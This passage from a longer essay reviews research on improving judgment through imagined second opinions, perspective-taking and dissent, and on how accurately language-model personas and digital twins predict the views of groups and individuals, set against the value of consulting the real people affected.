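It is easier to test whether people can give themselves a useful second opinion on questions with a known answer. Suppose an event took place in 1750, and someone guesses 1770 and then 1710. The guesses are off by 20 and 40 years, but their average, 1740, is off by only 10. Averaging cancels some of the error because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing. If the second guess had been 1790, also off by 40 years, the average would have been 1780, which is worse than the first guess. A second opinion can therefore be less accurate than the first and still help, if it errs in the other direction and not by too much.

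Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether people could produce such guesses on demand. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, without warning them that they would answer twice. Then 51 students guessed again. The other 50 could see their first answers and followed four steps for each. They assumed the answer was wrong, thought of a few reasons why, worked out whether those reasons suggested it was too early or too late, and made a new estimate on that basis. Herzog and Hertwig call this method dialectical bootstrapping.

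They then averaged each student's first guess with a second guess and measured how much the error shrank. For comparison, they averaged the first guesses of the students in the dialectical group with those of other people in the study.

| Source of the second guess | Reduction in error from averaging (percentage points) | Pairs that bracketed the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, guessing again | 0.3 | 7.9% |
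| Same person, after the four steps | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

By this measure, assuming you are wrong helps a little more than half as much as asking someone else. The difference is uncertain, because its confidence interval just includes zero. With this method, 36 of the 50 students became more accurate and 12 became less accurate. Even two different people's estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth in fewer than one case in five, so most of the time both people were wrong in the same direction.

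The two groups had different incentives, because the students who followed the four steps knew that only the better of their two guesses would count towards a prize. That might have encouraged them to be bolder. Herzog and Hertwig therefore gave the same incentive, without the four steps, to another 50 students, whose gain was only 0.7 points.

A more serious criticism concerns how Herzog and Hertwig measured the gain. They scored each student by the median gain across the 40 questions. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, noticed that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for those who followed the four steps. A repeated answer produces a gain of zero, and a large block of zeros in the middle of a student's ranked gains tends to make the median zero, even if the student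 improved on many of the other questions. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply guessed again.

White and Antonakis instead subtracted the median error of the averages from each student's median error on the first guesses. The improvement was 5.1 years in both groups, from a little over 130 years to a little over 125, so the four steps added no benefit on this measure.

Replying in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig conceded that the advantage of the four steps depends on the measure of accuracy, but they saw no reason to prefer a measure that ignores repeated answers. The instruction is meant to overcome people's reluctance to change their minds. They also pointed out that the advantage remained in two variants of their measure that White and Antonakis had tried.

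Both sides agree that averaging two guesses from one person beats relying on the first. They disagree about whether looking at the question differently helps more than simply guessing again, which matters more for imagined deliberation. If it doesn't, the benefit comes from cancelling random error, and the students gained nothing extra from the change in perspective. The improvement of 5.1 years is also only about 4% of the original error.

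### Guessing as someone you often disagree with

The four steps don't involve imagining anybody else, but Herzog and Hertwig mention a second study in which people forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election from their own perspective and then from that of a dissimilar person. The gains from averaging the two forecasts were similar to those in the study of historical dates.

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) tried a version of this on a much larger scale in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*. Across five experiments, 6,425 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom made 53,086 estimates of quantities such as the weight of the Liberty Bell and the share of its own oil that Saudi Arabia consumes. After their first estimate, some participants guessed again, while others gave the answer they thought a friend they often disagree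 with would give. Averaging the two estimates produced more accurate answers among those who imagined the friend's view.

*Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Behavioral Scientist, describes how they tested whether the disagreement mattered. They asked another group to answer as a friend they often agreed with, and this worked no better than guessing again. They also asked participants for the most extreme answer that they or the friend would consider. Those who imagined a disagreeing friend gave answers further from their first guess, which suggests that the exercise reduced that guess's influence.

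Van de Calseyde and Efendić concluded that imagining a disagreeing friend is likely to backfire when the true answer lies near the end of a scale. When participants estimated the percentage of American adults who own a mobile phone (95%), the method made the average worse. Most people presumably know that the figure is high, so a friend who disagrees has to give a much lower one.

A commentary, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, then challenged the main result. The original analysis allowed for some people and questions producing larger errors than others, but not for the disagreeing perspective helping on some questions and harming on others. If the effect varies this way, thousands of participants provide weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all answered a limited set of questions and a different set might have given a different result. When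 the commentary's reanalysis accounted for this variation, the benefit disappeared.

Three further experiments with 2,884 participants suggest that both sides were partly right. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025) reports that imagining someone who disagrees improves accuracy on difficult questions and reduces it on easier ones. This makes sense because a first guess on an easy question is usually close to the truth, and a deliberately different second guess moves the average away from it. A study that mixes easy and difficult questions could find a benefit or none, depending on the mix. Another reanalysis of inner-crowd data, *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, also describes the effects of diversity on estimates as "often conditional".

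To use this finding, the chief executive has to judge how hard a question is before knowing the answer. The equipment's earnings over ten years are probably hard to estimate, so it would make sense to estimate them a second time as the sceptical engineer. Last year's maintenance bill at the existing plant is probably easy to estimate, and estimating it again as the engineer would make the answer worse. The danger is that a hard question will feel easy, because the chief executive is then least likely to consult anybody, real or imagined.

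### From one imagined opponent to three

These experiments are the best evidence that an imagined opponent can improve a person's judgment, and they partly answer Landemore and Mercier's worry. People can think beyond their first opinion when told to, at least enough to improve an estimate. But Herzog and Hertwig don't claim that people do this spontaneously. People may also make poor use of the second opinion, since research cited by Van de Calseyde and Efendić shows that they are rather averse to combining judgments. A chief executive who imagines the engineer's estimate may then ignore it.

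Averaging also meets only some of the chief executive's needs. It can combine two estimates of the carbon saved, but not the sustainability director's belief in a duty with the finance director's concern for returns. The midpoint between two good plans can also be a terrible plan, as it was on the invented landscape of plant sizes. When the students in Basel thought of reasons why they might be wrong, this was closer to argument surfacing. However, Herzog and Hertwig scored only the dates, so we can't tell from the results whether the reasons were good or whether the students would have thought of them anyway.

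The experiments also don't show what happens as the number of imagined people grows. Herzog and Hertwig assume that someone who answers the same question twice will draw on roughly the same knowledge unless something prompts them to do otherwise. Someone who imagines a third and a fourth colleague would still have only their own knowledge to draw on. If the chief executive has never heard that the equipment corrodes in salty air, none of the imagined executives will mention it, however distinct their personalities are. Goodin's requirement that the imagination be well informed therefore matters more than the number of people imagined.

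The experiments also made few demands on memory. The students who followed the four steps had their first answers in front of them and had to think of only one alternative at a time. People guessing how a disagreeable friend would estimate the weight of the Liberty Bell have only that friend to keep in mind, and don't have to imagine the friend answering anyone else. Park and colleagues' objection applies when people have to attend to several voices at once. Studies of role thinking, in which people forecast a conflict by considering each party's position, come closer to the chief executive's task.

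## The case for asking the people themselves

When researchers had people guess as a disagreeing friend would, they scored the guesses against the true answer, not against what the friend would have said. That makes sense for a question like the weight of the Liberty Bell. But a chief executive who wants to know why an engineer objects needs the engineer's own reasons. The executive could imagine those reasons or have a language model write them, but either would be a guess, and the executive could ask the engineer instead.

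### In someone else's shoes

Most people expect imagining another person's perspective to help them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 people online about tests of how well people read each other. They asked who would do better, people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes or people given no special instruction. About 68% chose the first group, 16% chose the second, and the rest expected no difference.

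The researchers then ran 25 experiments to find out. In the first 15, participants judged strangers. In some, they named the emotion in photographs of faces, postures or eyes. In others, they watched short videos and decided whether a smile was genuine or a speaker was lying. Those who tried to take the stranger's perspective worked more slowly and were less accurate. In the first experiment they identified 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, against 19.1 in the control group. The average loss in accuracy over the 15 experiments was small, at 0.26 standard deviations, and the results varied. Three of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss and one, on fake smiles, showed a significant gain. Perspective-takers were also slightly less confident.

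A photograph gives people little information, so the next nine experiments used partners, or strangers who had just met. Participants predicted how much the other person would like bowling, a film or a sexist joke, or whether they would agree with various opinions. In the experiment closest to office life, MBA students acted out a 20-minute performance review, one as a manager expecting promotion and the other as a senior partner with doubts, and then each guessed what the other thought. Perspective-taking didn't reliably improve any of these guesses. Over the nine experiments, perspective-takers' predictions were 0.16 standard deviations further from the real answers than the other group's. The groups didn't differ reliably in confidence or on two other measures of accuracy, and both greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right.

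Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking reduced accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Setting aside your own view can make your predictions worse if the other person shares it. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed those preferences matched their own. A chief executive who agrees with the finance director about most things could likewise misjudge the director's view by trying too hard to imagine a difference.

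These results count less against imagined deliberation than they seem to. The control groups were also predicting what somebody else thought, so the experiments show only that trying harder to take another person's perspective doesn't help people who are already considering that person. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective-taking might still prompt politicians to use what they already know about citizens before proposing a policy. It could also help a chief executive who would otherwise forget the maintenance crew. The experiments measured how well people predicted feelings, preferences and opinions, and none tested whether imagining another person helps anyone find a good argument.

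### What a conversation adds

The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining with asking. Its 104 couples had been together for ten years on average, so it also offers evidence on whether long acquaintance makes imagination accurate. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "Our family is too heavily in debt today", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The couples talked without giving numbers, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into a rating.

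| What the predictor did | Average error (points) | Correlation with real answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Took the partner's perspective | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

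Asking about everything reduced the average error by about 40%, while taking the partner's perspective increased it by 17%. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. But the researchers had chosen statements with largely unrelated answers, and one answer usually tells you something about others. For example, an engineer worried about maintenance probably has a view on spare parts too.

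The predictors hardly noticed how much asking had helped. The groups' average confidence ranged from 6.65 to 7.55 on a scale from 0 to 10, with no reliable difference between them. A chief executive who has only imagined the engineer's view may therefore feel about as sure of it as one who has asked the engineer.

Eyal and colleagues expect accuracy to improve only when people get new information that is better than what they would otherwise have used. By that reasoning, a language model has an advantage over imagination, because it can supply facts about engineers and carbon equipment that the chief executive never knew, though not what this engineer saw at the test site last week.

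Epley's *Be Mindwise*, an extract from a 2014 book, describes an American unit in Afghanistan that wanted civilians to phone in sightings of Taliban fighters. By one officer's estimate, the unit spent $2 million on billboards and banners, but few people called. The officers assumed that civilians didn't know the number or didn't want to inform on anyone. When they asked, they learned that the Taliban shut down the phone towers before coming into town. This is only one officer's story, but it shows that asking people can reveal considerations the askers had missed, as well as correct their predictions. A language model might have listed dead phone lines among the possible reasons, but the officers would still have had to ask someone to find out which reason was right.

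### Disagreement that somebody means

Another argument for asking is that people may think harder when their opponent is sincere. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at partitioned computers and considered how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum, and the messages they read from the rest of the group were scripted. In some groups, one member appeared to believe in a high sum and argued for it. In others, that member made the same arguments as a devil's advocate, at the experimenter's request. In the remaining groups, nobody dissented.

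Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

One possible explanation is that people discount a devil's advocate who may not believe the argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups discussing a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. All four again used identical words. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. The devil's advocate known to agree with the argument did no better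 than the other two, so being asked to play the part was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth offers some possible reasons. Someone playing a part doesn't show the courage of a person who stands alone against a group. You also can't persuade them to change their position, so there is less point in arguing back. A sincere, persistent opponent makes you face the possibility that you are wrong. The experiments don't show which reason matters most, but the cause must lie in what participants believed about the speaker, since nothing else differed.

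This is a problem for both imagined and synthetic deliberation, because the chief executive knows that the imagined engineer is made up and that the model's engineer is following a prompt. If Nemeth is right, even an exact copy of the engineer's case would provoke less thought than the real engineer would. That is an extrapolation, because the participants in both experiments thought they were dealing with people.

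A more recent experiment with a language model had a similar result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option. In one condition, the junior could privately send objections to an AI system, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Seniors often disregarded these objections, even though they came from the junior. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors rated how safe they felt to speak at 3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 without the AI. They were happier when the system posted only its own counterarguments, and some said this made the discussion more open, but the final decisions hardly changed.

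Role-played disagreement can still be better than none. In a 1990 review by Schwenk, cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, found that real differences of opinion were more effective than a devil's advocate at stopping groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. The two can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course of action were less inclined to persist when they had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate.

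A language model may also play devil's advocate better than a colleague. According to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people often argue weakly for points they don't believe, and colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. Nemeth's scripts avoided the first problem by giving every dissenter the same arguments. But in an ordinary meeting, a model's well-argued objection might do more good than a colleague's half-hearted one, even if neither does as much good as a sincere objection.

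### Having a say

Accuracy and stimulation are both benefits to the decision-maker, whereas the moral argument for asking concerns the people affected.

*Justice After Identity* condemned "technocratic ventriloquism" but is otherwise sympathetic to using language models in moral reasoning. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or talents. A language model might instead approach impartiality by drawing on the written viewpoints of a vast number of people, which the paper calls a "view from everywhere".

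The paper also distinguishes three levels at which a persona might imitate a group. It could copy the group's vocabulary, match its average attitudes, or reproduce how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree among themselves. Only the last would count as a serious simulation of their moral reasoning. But even that would not fulfill a government's duty to consult a community, because "people possess not only opinions but political standing".

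Suppose a persona of the maintenance crew objects to night shifts, so the chief executive drops them from the plan. The real crew might have accepted night shifts and objected to working alone. If they never see the transcript, nobody will correct the mistake. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that answer to the people they speak for, adds that people who are simulated cannot penalize a system that misrepresents them. The crew could vote out a union representative who made the same mistake.

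How much this matters depends on who is owed a say. The argument is strongest for public bodies. A chief executive probably owes the crew and the plant's neighbours a say, since they would bear the risks, but doesn't owe one to a rival firm whose response the company wants to predict.

One advantage of synthetic deliberation over imagination here is that the chief executive can show the crew a transcript and ask what is wrong with it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that such a review is not enough, and that affected communities should help design the scenarios and choose which outcomes to measure. It also recommends that, before the results inform policy, the communities get a plain-language account of them and a formal opportunity to contest how those results are interpreted.

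Asking people doesn't guarantee that they will speak freely. Lee and colleagues review research showing that people with little power often agree in public while disagreeing in private. They add that anonymous feedback can fail in small groups, where an unusual opinion reveals who holds it. If the chief executive asks four technicians whether they mind the new equipment, they may say it's fine even if they do mind. Eyal and colleagues also concede that people may lie or may not know their own minds, so they recommend asking in a situation where people can answer honestly.

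### When nobody can answer

Often the decision-maker can't ask. The matter may be urgent, or secret because news of the investment would move the share price. It may be at such an early stage that there are thirty rough plans, too many to consult the crew about each. The people may not have been born yet, or they may be hostile, like an activist investor with reason to mislead the board. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which is mostly a warning about systems that model individual minds, accepts that simulation may reduce harm where trial and error on real people is costly or dangerous.

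*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) replies more broadly that, for a public body, the realistic alternative to a simulation may be no consultation at all, or one that commercial or political interests can hijack. American agencies have received millions of public comments, many of them fake or manipulated. The paper concedes that a simulation is less precise than a full survey and becomes less reliable as the simulated group gets narrower, which is a problem for anyone simulating a group as narrow as the maintenance crew of a single plant.

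Some of these obstacles are better reasons for not asking than others. Urgency may excuse the chief executive from asking people tonight, but not from asking them next week if the decision can still be changed. Secrecy is easier to abuse, because the person who decides what is secret may also be the one who would rather not hear the answer. Future people can't be asked, so having a model voice their views doesn't replace consulting them.

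Hostility creates a different problem, because people tend to have inaccurate beliefs about their opponents. Epley describes an experiment in which groups of four negotiated over a shared stock of cod, each person representing a different fishing group. Some participants first considered what each of the others would think was a fair catch. This increased distrust and made them more selfish, and their groups exhausted the simulated stock fastest. So when a decision-maker can't rely on an opponent's answers, imagining those answers isn't a safe substitute.

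### Better questions, or none

Simulation and consultation can be used together. The couples who asked about half the statements learned nothing about the other half, so it matters a great deal which questions people ask. Before phoning the engineer, the chief executive could have a language model produce twenty possible objections and use the call to find out which of them the engineer holds. The executive would be wise to leave room for objections that aren't on the list, since a survey that offered Afghan civilians only the officers' two explanations would have missed the phone towers.

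*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, makes a similar distinction. A simulated audience can suggest that residents might ask about cost and timing, but it can't show how many of them need that information. A city needs that number to judge whether leaving the information out matters.

The danger is that institutions will use simulated participants to prepare for a consultation and then treat the simulation as the consultation. Start-ups already sell "synthetic audiences" that are supposed to predict how the public will react to a proposal. *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation is slower, more expensive or more resistant. Avoiding resistance is the most worrying of these motives, since a consultation is often meant to discover it. Even *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*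 (2026), which reports a simulated poll on nuclear reactors, concludes that its results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

A decision-maker may not notice that anything is missing, just as the couples who only imagined each other's answers felt about as confident as those who asked. A firm could guard against this by deciding whom it will ask, and when, before running the simulation, because a convincing transcript can make asking people seem unnecessary.

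## Does a model represent a perspective at least as well as a person does?

When the chief executive can't phone the engineer, the chief executive can guess what the engineer would say or ask a language model to guess. Park and colleagues' reasonable emulation assumption is that the model's guess is at least as good as the chief executive's. Testing this requires an experiment in which a person and a model use the same information to predict what someone else will say, and researchers score both predictions against what that person actually says.

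Most studies of personas score only the model, so they don't show whether it does better than a person would. Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of an engineer's answers. That is a good reason to use it if the chief executive would have got only 50% right, but a chief executive who would have got 70% right has good reason not to.

A model's accuracy also depends on whether a decision-maker wants to know what a group thinks on average, what one particular person thinks, or which arguments someone with a given perspective would offer. If 70% of technicians dislike night shifts, a model that predicts 70% is exactly right about the group, but it may still be unable to predict whether the technician on duty tonight dislikes them, or why.

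### What a group thinks on average

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how well people and models predict a group's average view. The study used 120 online comments, some of them abusive. People in the United States first said whether they found a comment toxic, which gave the real share of women, men and non-binary people who did. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment. Other people, who hadn't seen those ratings, then estimated the share for one of the groups, sometimes their own. Language models made the same estimates.

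For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the truth than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many others would find a comment toxic. But accuracy varied greatly between models, and some did worse than people.

Amin and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the expected squared error when you average k estimates from one kind of predictor:

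expected squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, or how far this kind of predictor is too high or too low on average. V is the variance, or how much individual estimates scatter around that average. The error correlation, γ, is 0 if individual errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term.

With a single estimate, k is 1 and the formula reduces to μ² + V. People's estimates scatter widely because they know different people and vary in mood and attention. A model gives almost the same number every time, so nearly all of its error is bias, and it can be noticeably biased and still be more accurate than one person. A crowd has a better chance against the model because averaging removes some of the scatter. In the experiment, the benefit of averaging people's estimates grew quickly at first and then levelled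 off. A model has its biggest advantage over one person working alone, such as the chief executive imagining the maintenance crew.

One model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers. Some arithmetic shows how modest that standard can be. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four randomly chosen women's answers will typically miss by about 24 percentage points. A model could miss by 24 points too and match them. (Four answers would come much closer on a comment that nearly everyone agrees about.)

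Models did even better in another experiment, where they had the unfair advantage of predicting the average opinion while people gave their own. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than any of the 555 American participants' own ratings were, and three later models beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of the participants.

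Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is already a person's estimate of a shared norm. This is partly true, but someone who thinks it's fine to curse on a bus may know that most people disagree. The models also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.43. Different models tended to make similar mistakes, so checking with a second model wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

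### Starting from your own view

One common explanation for people's errors is egocentric anchoring, in which they start from their own view and don't adjust it enough. Amin and colleagues describe how this can combine with a second problem, a skewed picture of who belongs to the group whose views they are estimating. Suppose a man estimates what percentage of women would find a comment about harassment toxic. He may forget the women who are most sensitive to such comments, and he may also judge the comment by his own higher threshold. Both mistakes lower his estimate. If each lowers it by 10 points, he is 20 points off and his squared error is 400, twice what you would get by squaring the two mistakes separately and adding them.

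Amin and colleagues call this coupling and expect less of it in models. A model's picture of a group comes mostly from the text it learned from, while the way it turns that picture into a number depends more on later training, so the two errors are less likely to be in the same direction. There is suggestive evidence for this: people predicted less accurately for groups they didn't belong to, while a model's accuracy varied less between groups. But the difference was much larger when women predicted men's views than when men predicted women's, which the theory doesn't predict.

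People can badly misjudge one another's attitudes to climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income to help address climate change, and estimated how many others in their country would. On average across countries, they underestimated the share who said they would give by 28.7 percentage points.

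People guessed wrong because they thought others were less willing than they were themselves. Egocentric anchoring alone can't explain this. If all respondents had assumed that everyone else shared their own answer, the average guess in each country would have equalled the true share. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the error as projection with a systematic downward bias. A chief executive who cares about emissions could make the same mistake about the workforce and expect resistance that isn't there.

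The models in this study were good at predicting what people in each country *believed* about others' willingness, not how willing people really were. In the main runs, the prompt included the true figure for willingness. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then missed people's beliefs by 4.6 points on average, about the same as a standard statistical model. When the prompt gave only the country's name, it missed by 7.6 points. Accuracy was lower in poorer countries and those with less internet access. The 4.6 points is the model's error in predicting people's beliefs, so comparing it with the 28.7-point error in those beliefs doesn't show that models understand the public better than the public does. The study doesn't show how far off the models would have been if they had estimated true willingness without being given it.

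A model that predicts a common misconception so well has evidently learned what people believe about one another. When a user asks it to speak for a group, the answer may reflect what other people believe about the group instead of the group's own views.

### Knowing the comment or knowing the group

An estimate can also be accurate without depending on the group. Almost everyone agrees that some comments are toxic and others harmless, so a model could predict women's views quite well by judging how offensive a comment is in general. To check for this, Amin and colleagues took each comment and subtracted the share of one group that found it toxic from the share of another, then did the same with the predictions. A predictor that ignores the group will predict no difference, however accurate its estimates are.

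On this test, the models' advantage largely disappeared. For differences between women and men, the correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.34 for the best model, 0.27 for people predicting their own group and 0.35 for people predicting the other group. None of the gaps between people and models was statistically reliable. For differences between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for people predicting their own group and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the larger models. Only GPT-5.1, with little or moderate reasoning, did about as well as people. (Women and non-binary people agreed so closely that there was almost nothing to predict.)

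This matters because the main claimed advantage of synthetic deliberation is that it keeps perspectives distinct. A chief executive needs a model to show what the engineer would say that the finance director wouldn't, not to explain that the equipment costs money and cuts emissions. A model's ability to predict an average is weak evidence that it can do this.

Models also tend to do worse with narrower groups. Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on increasingly specific descriptions, using a separate set of ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Errors grew for every model as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But when the description narrowed from Generation Z to men of that generation with no more than a high-school education, several models became more accurate. Accuracy seems to depend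 on how much a model has learned about a group, which is hard to judge from the outside. The people who maintain carbon equipment, for example, are a small group, but they may have written a great deal about it in manuals and online forums.

Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to moral or policy questions without further testing. Another important difference from synthetic deliberation is that their models estimated a percentage rather than role-playing a person.

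### When the model speaks as a member

Playing the members of a group is much harder for a model than it might seem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested how well a model does this before starting its simulated discussions. The researchers gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from two national surveys. Each persona had an age, sex, education, region, occupation and short life story, and chose between two positions shown in random order. The surveys had offered more options, so the researchers converted the respondents' answers into shares for the same two positions. The main model was GPT-6-sol.

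| Preference | Personas (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before economic growth | 90 | 68 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 43 | 54 |
| Adapting to climate change before switching energy sources | 97 | 70 |
| Renewable energy technology before recycling technology | 12 | 51 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 61 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 79 | 58 |
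| Tax benefits for families before cash support | 11 | 56 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved homes for families | 98 | 53 |

Within demographic groups, the personas differed from the survey by 29 points on average, and that figure ranged from 21 to 30 across the six models. GPT-6-sol, a 2026 model, was no closer than GPT-4.1-mini, which is more than a year older, so we can't assume that newer models will solve the problem.

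No human predictor took part, but someone who knew nothing about Korea and guessed an even split on every question would have missed the eight national figures by about 9 points on average. The personas did worse, missing by 31 points on average, and those of the most accurate model missed by 23. This doesn't prove that a person imagining Korean voters would do better than the personas, because people might also imagine lopsided majorities.

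The method of counting may be part of the problem. If every persona leans only slightly towards flexible work but has to pick a side, they will all pick it, and a weak preference will look unanimous. Adding randomness to the models' choices should reduce this effect, but the average gap stayed at 31 points. Letting the personas choose a neutral answer didn't help either.

The personas also failed to show how groups differ. The researchers made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as whether older or younger people were more supportive of stronger penalties. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in the other 10. They did no better when the real difference was larger than five points, matching 14 of 39 and reversing 19. A later test used profiles from a real poll on nuclear power, and these included party affiliation. In that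 test, models usually identified the more supportive group when the difference was larger than five points. Age and region may be weak predictors of what a person thinks of housing loans.

Within each group, the personas were far too alike. The researchers gave them three environmental questions from the original survey, each of which asks people to choose their top two answers from eight or nine. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics. A chief executive who asks a model for the views of five technicians may therefore get much the same view five times.

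Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this problem flattening, which means making the members of a group more alike than they are. They also found a kind of misportrayal that matters even with a single persona. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model given an explicit demographic label tends to answer the way outsiders talk about the group, not the way its members see things. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with political personas, which had the right broad party leanings but varied too little and reproduced ideological stereotypes.

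Most survey questions can't show whether an answer comes from inside or outside a group, because insiders and outsiders often expect the same answer. Kang and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the two groups disagree. Republicans and Democrats, for example, give different answers about how far Republicans would go to undermine democracy for their party's benefit, and a Republican persona would have to give the Republicans' answer. Personas built from the usual short descriptions reproduced such differences poorly. Kang and colleagues instead gave each persona a long, consistent life story in the form of an interview, which improved the match with real answers by up to 87% on their measure.

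That improvement isn't readily available to a chief executive with a chatbot. Kang and colleagues used models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, because that training tends to give every character a voice that is "often liberal, professional, and cautious in tone". A chatbot's engineer may sound convincing in that voice, but its finance director would tend to sound the same.

People also flatten and stereotype. The surveys that Kang and colleagues used show that American partisans overestimate the other side's willingness to subvert democracy. A model that portrays Republicans as Democrats imagine them would be no better or worse than a Democrat imagining them, but a Republican who already knows other Republicans would lose something by consulting it. So the evidence of flattening counts against population simulation, but it doesn't refute reasonable emulation. Refuting that would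 take a study in which people imagine the members of a group one by one, so that we can compare how varied and accurate their imagined members are with those a model produces.

The two kinds of study suggest that a model can estimate quite accurately what share of a group would object to something, yet be unable to act out that group convincingly. Amin and colleagues also cite research in which models described the spread of opinions more accurately than they could simulate it through role-play. So a chief executive who wants to know how many technicians would object to night shifts should ask the model for an estimate rather than interview twenty simulated technicians and count the objections.

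### What one person thinks

The chief executive, though, wants to know about three particular colleagues, not finance directors in general. Only a few studies have compared how well people and models predict individuals. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed. For each post, five language models and six strangers then tried to name those emotions. Three of the strangers shared the post's author's age group, sex and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

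| Predictor | Share of emotions named that were right | Share of the author's emotions found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models were right about as often as people when they named an emotion, but they found many more of the emotions that a post's author had marked. People similar to the author did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, sex and race helped only slightly. The models still missed half of the emotions that authors marked in their own posts. These were 2024 models, so current ones may do better.

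The models did better here, but the conditions suited them because everyone was reading a stranger's words. The chief executive, by contrast, knows the engineer and has to predict a reaction to something the engineer hasn't written about yet.

A model can try to represent a particular person if it has enough information about them. Researchers call this a digital twin. Joon Sung Park (not the Park who proposed synthetic deliberation) and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins predicted people's survey answers 83% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But personas based only on demographic information reached 74%, so the interviews added only 9 percentage points.

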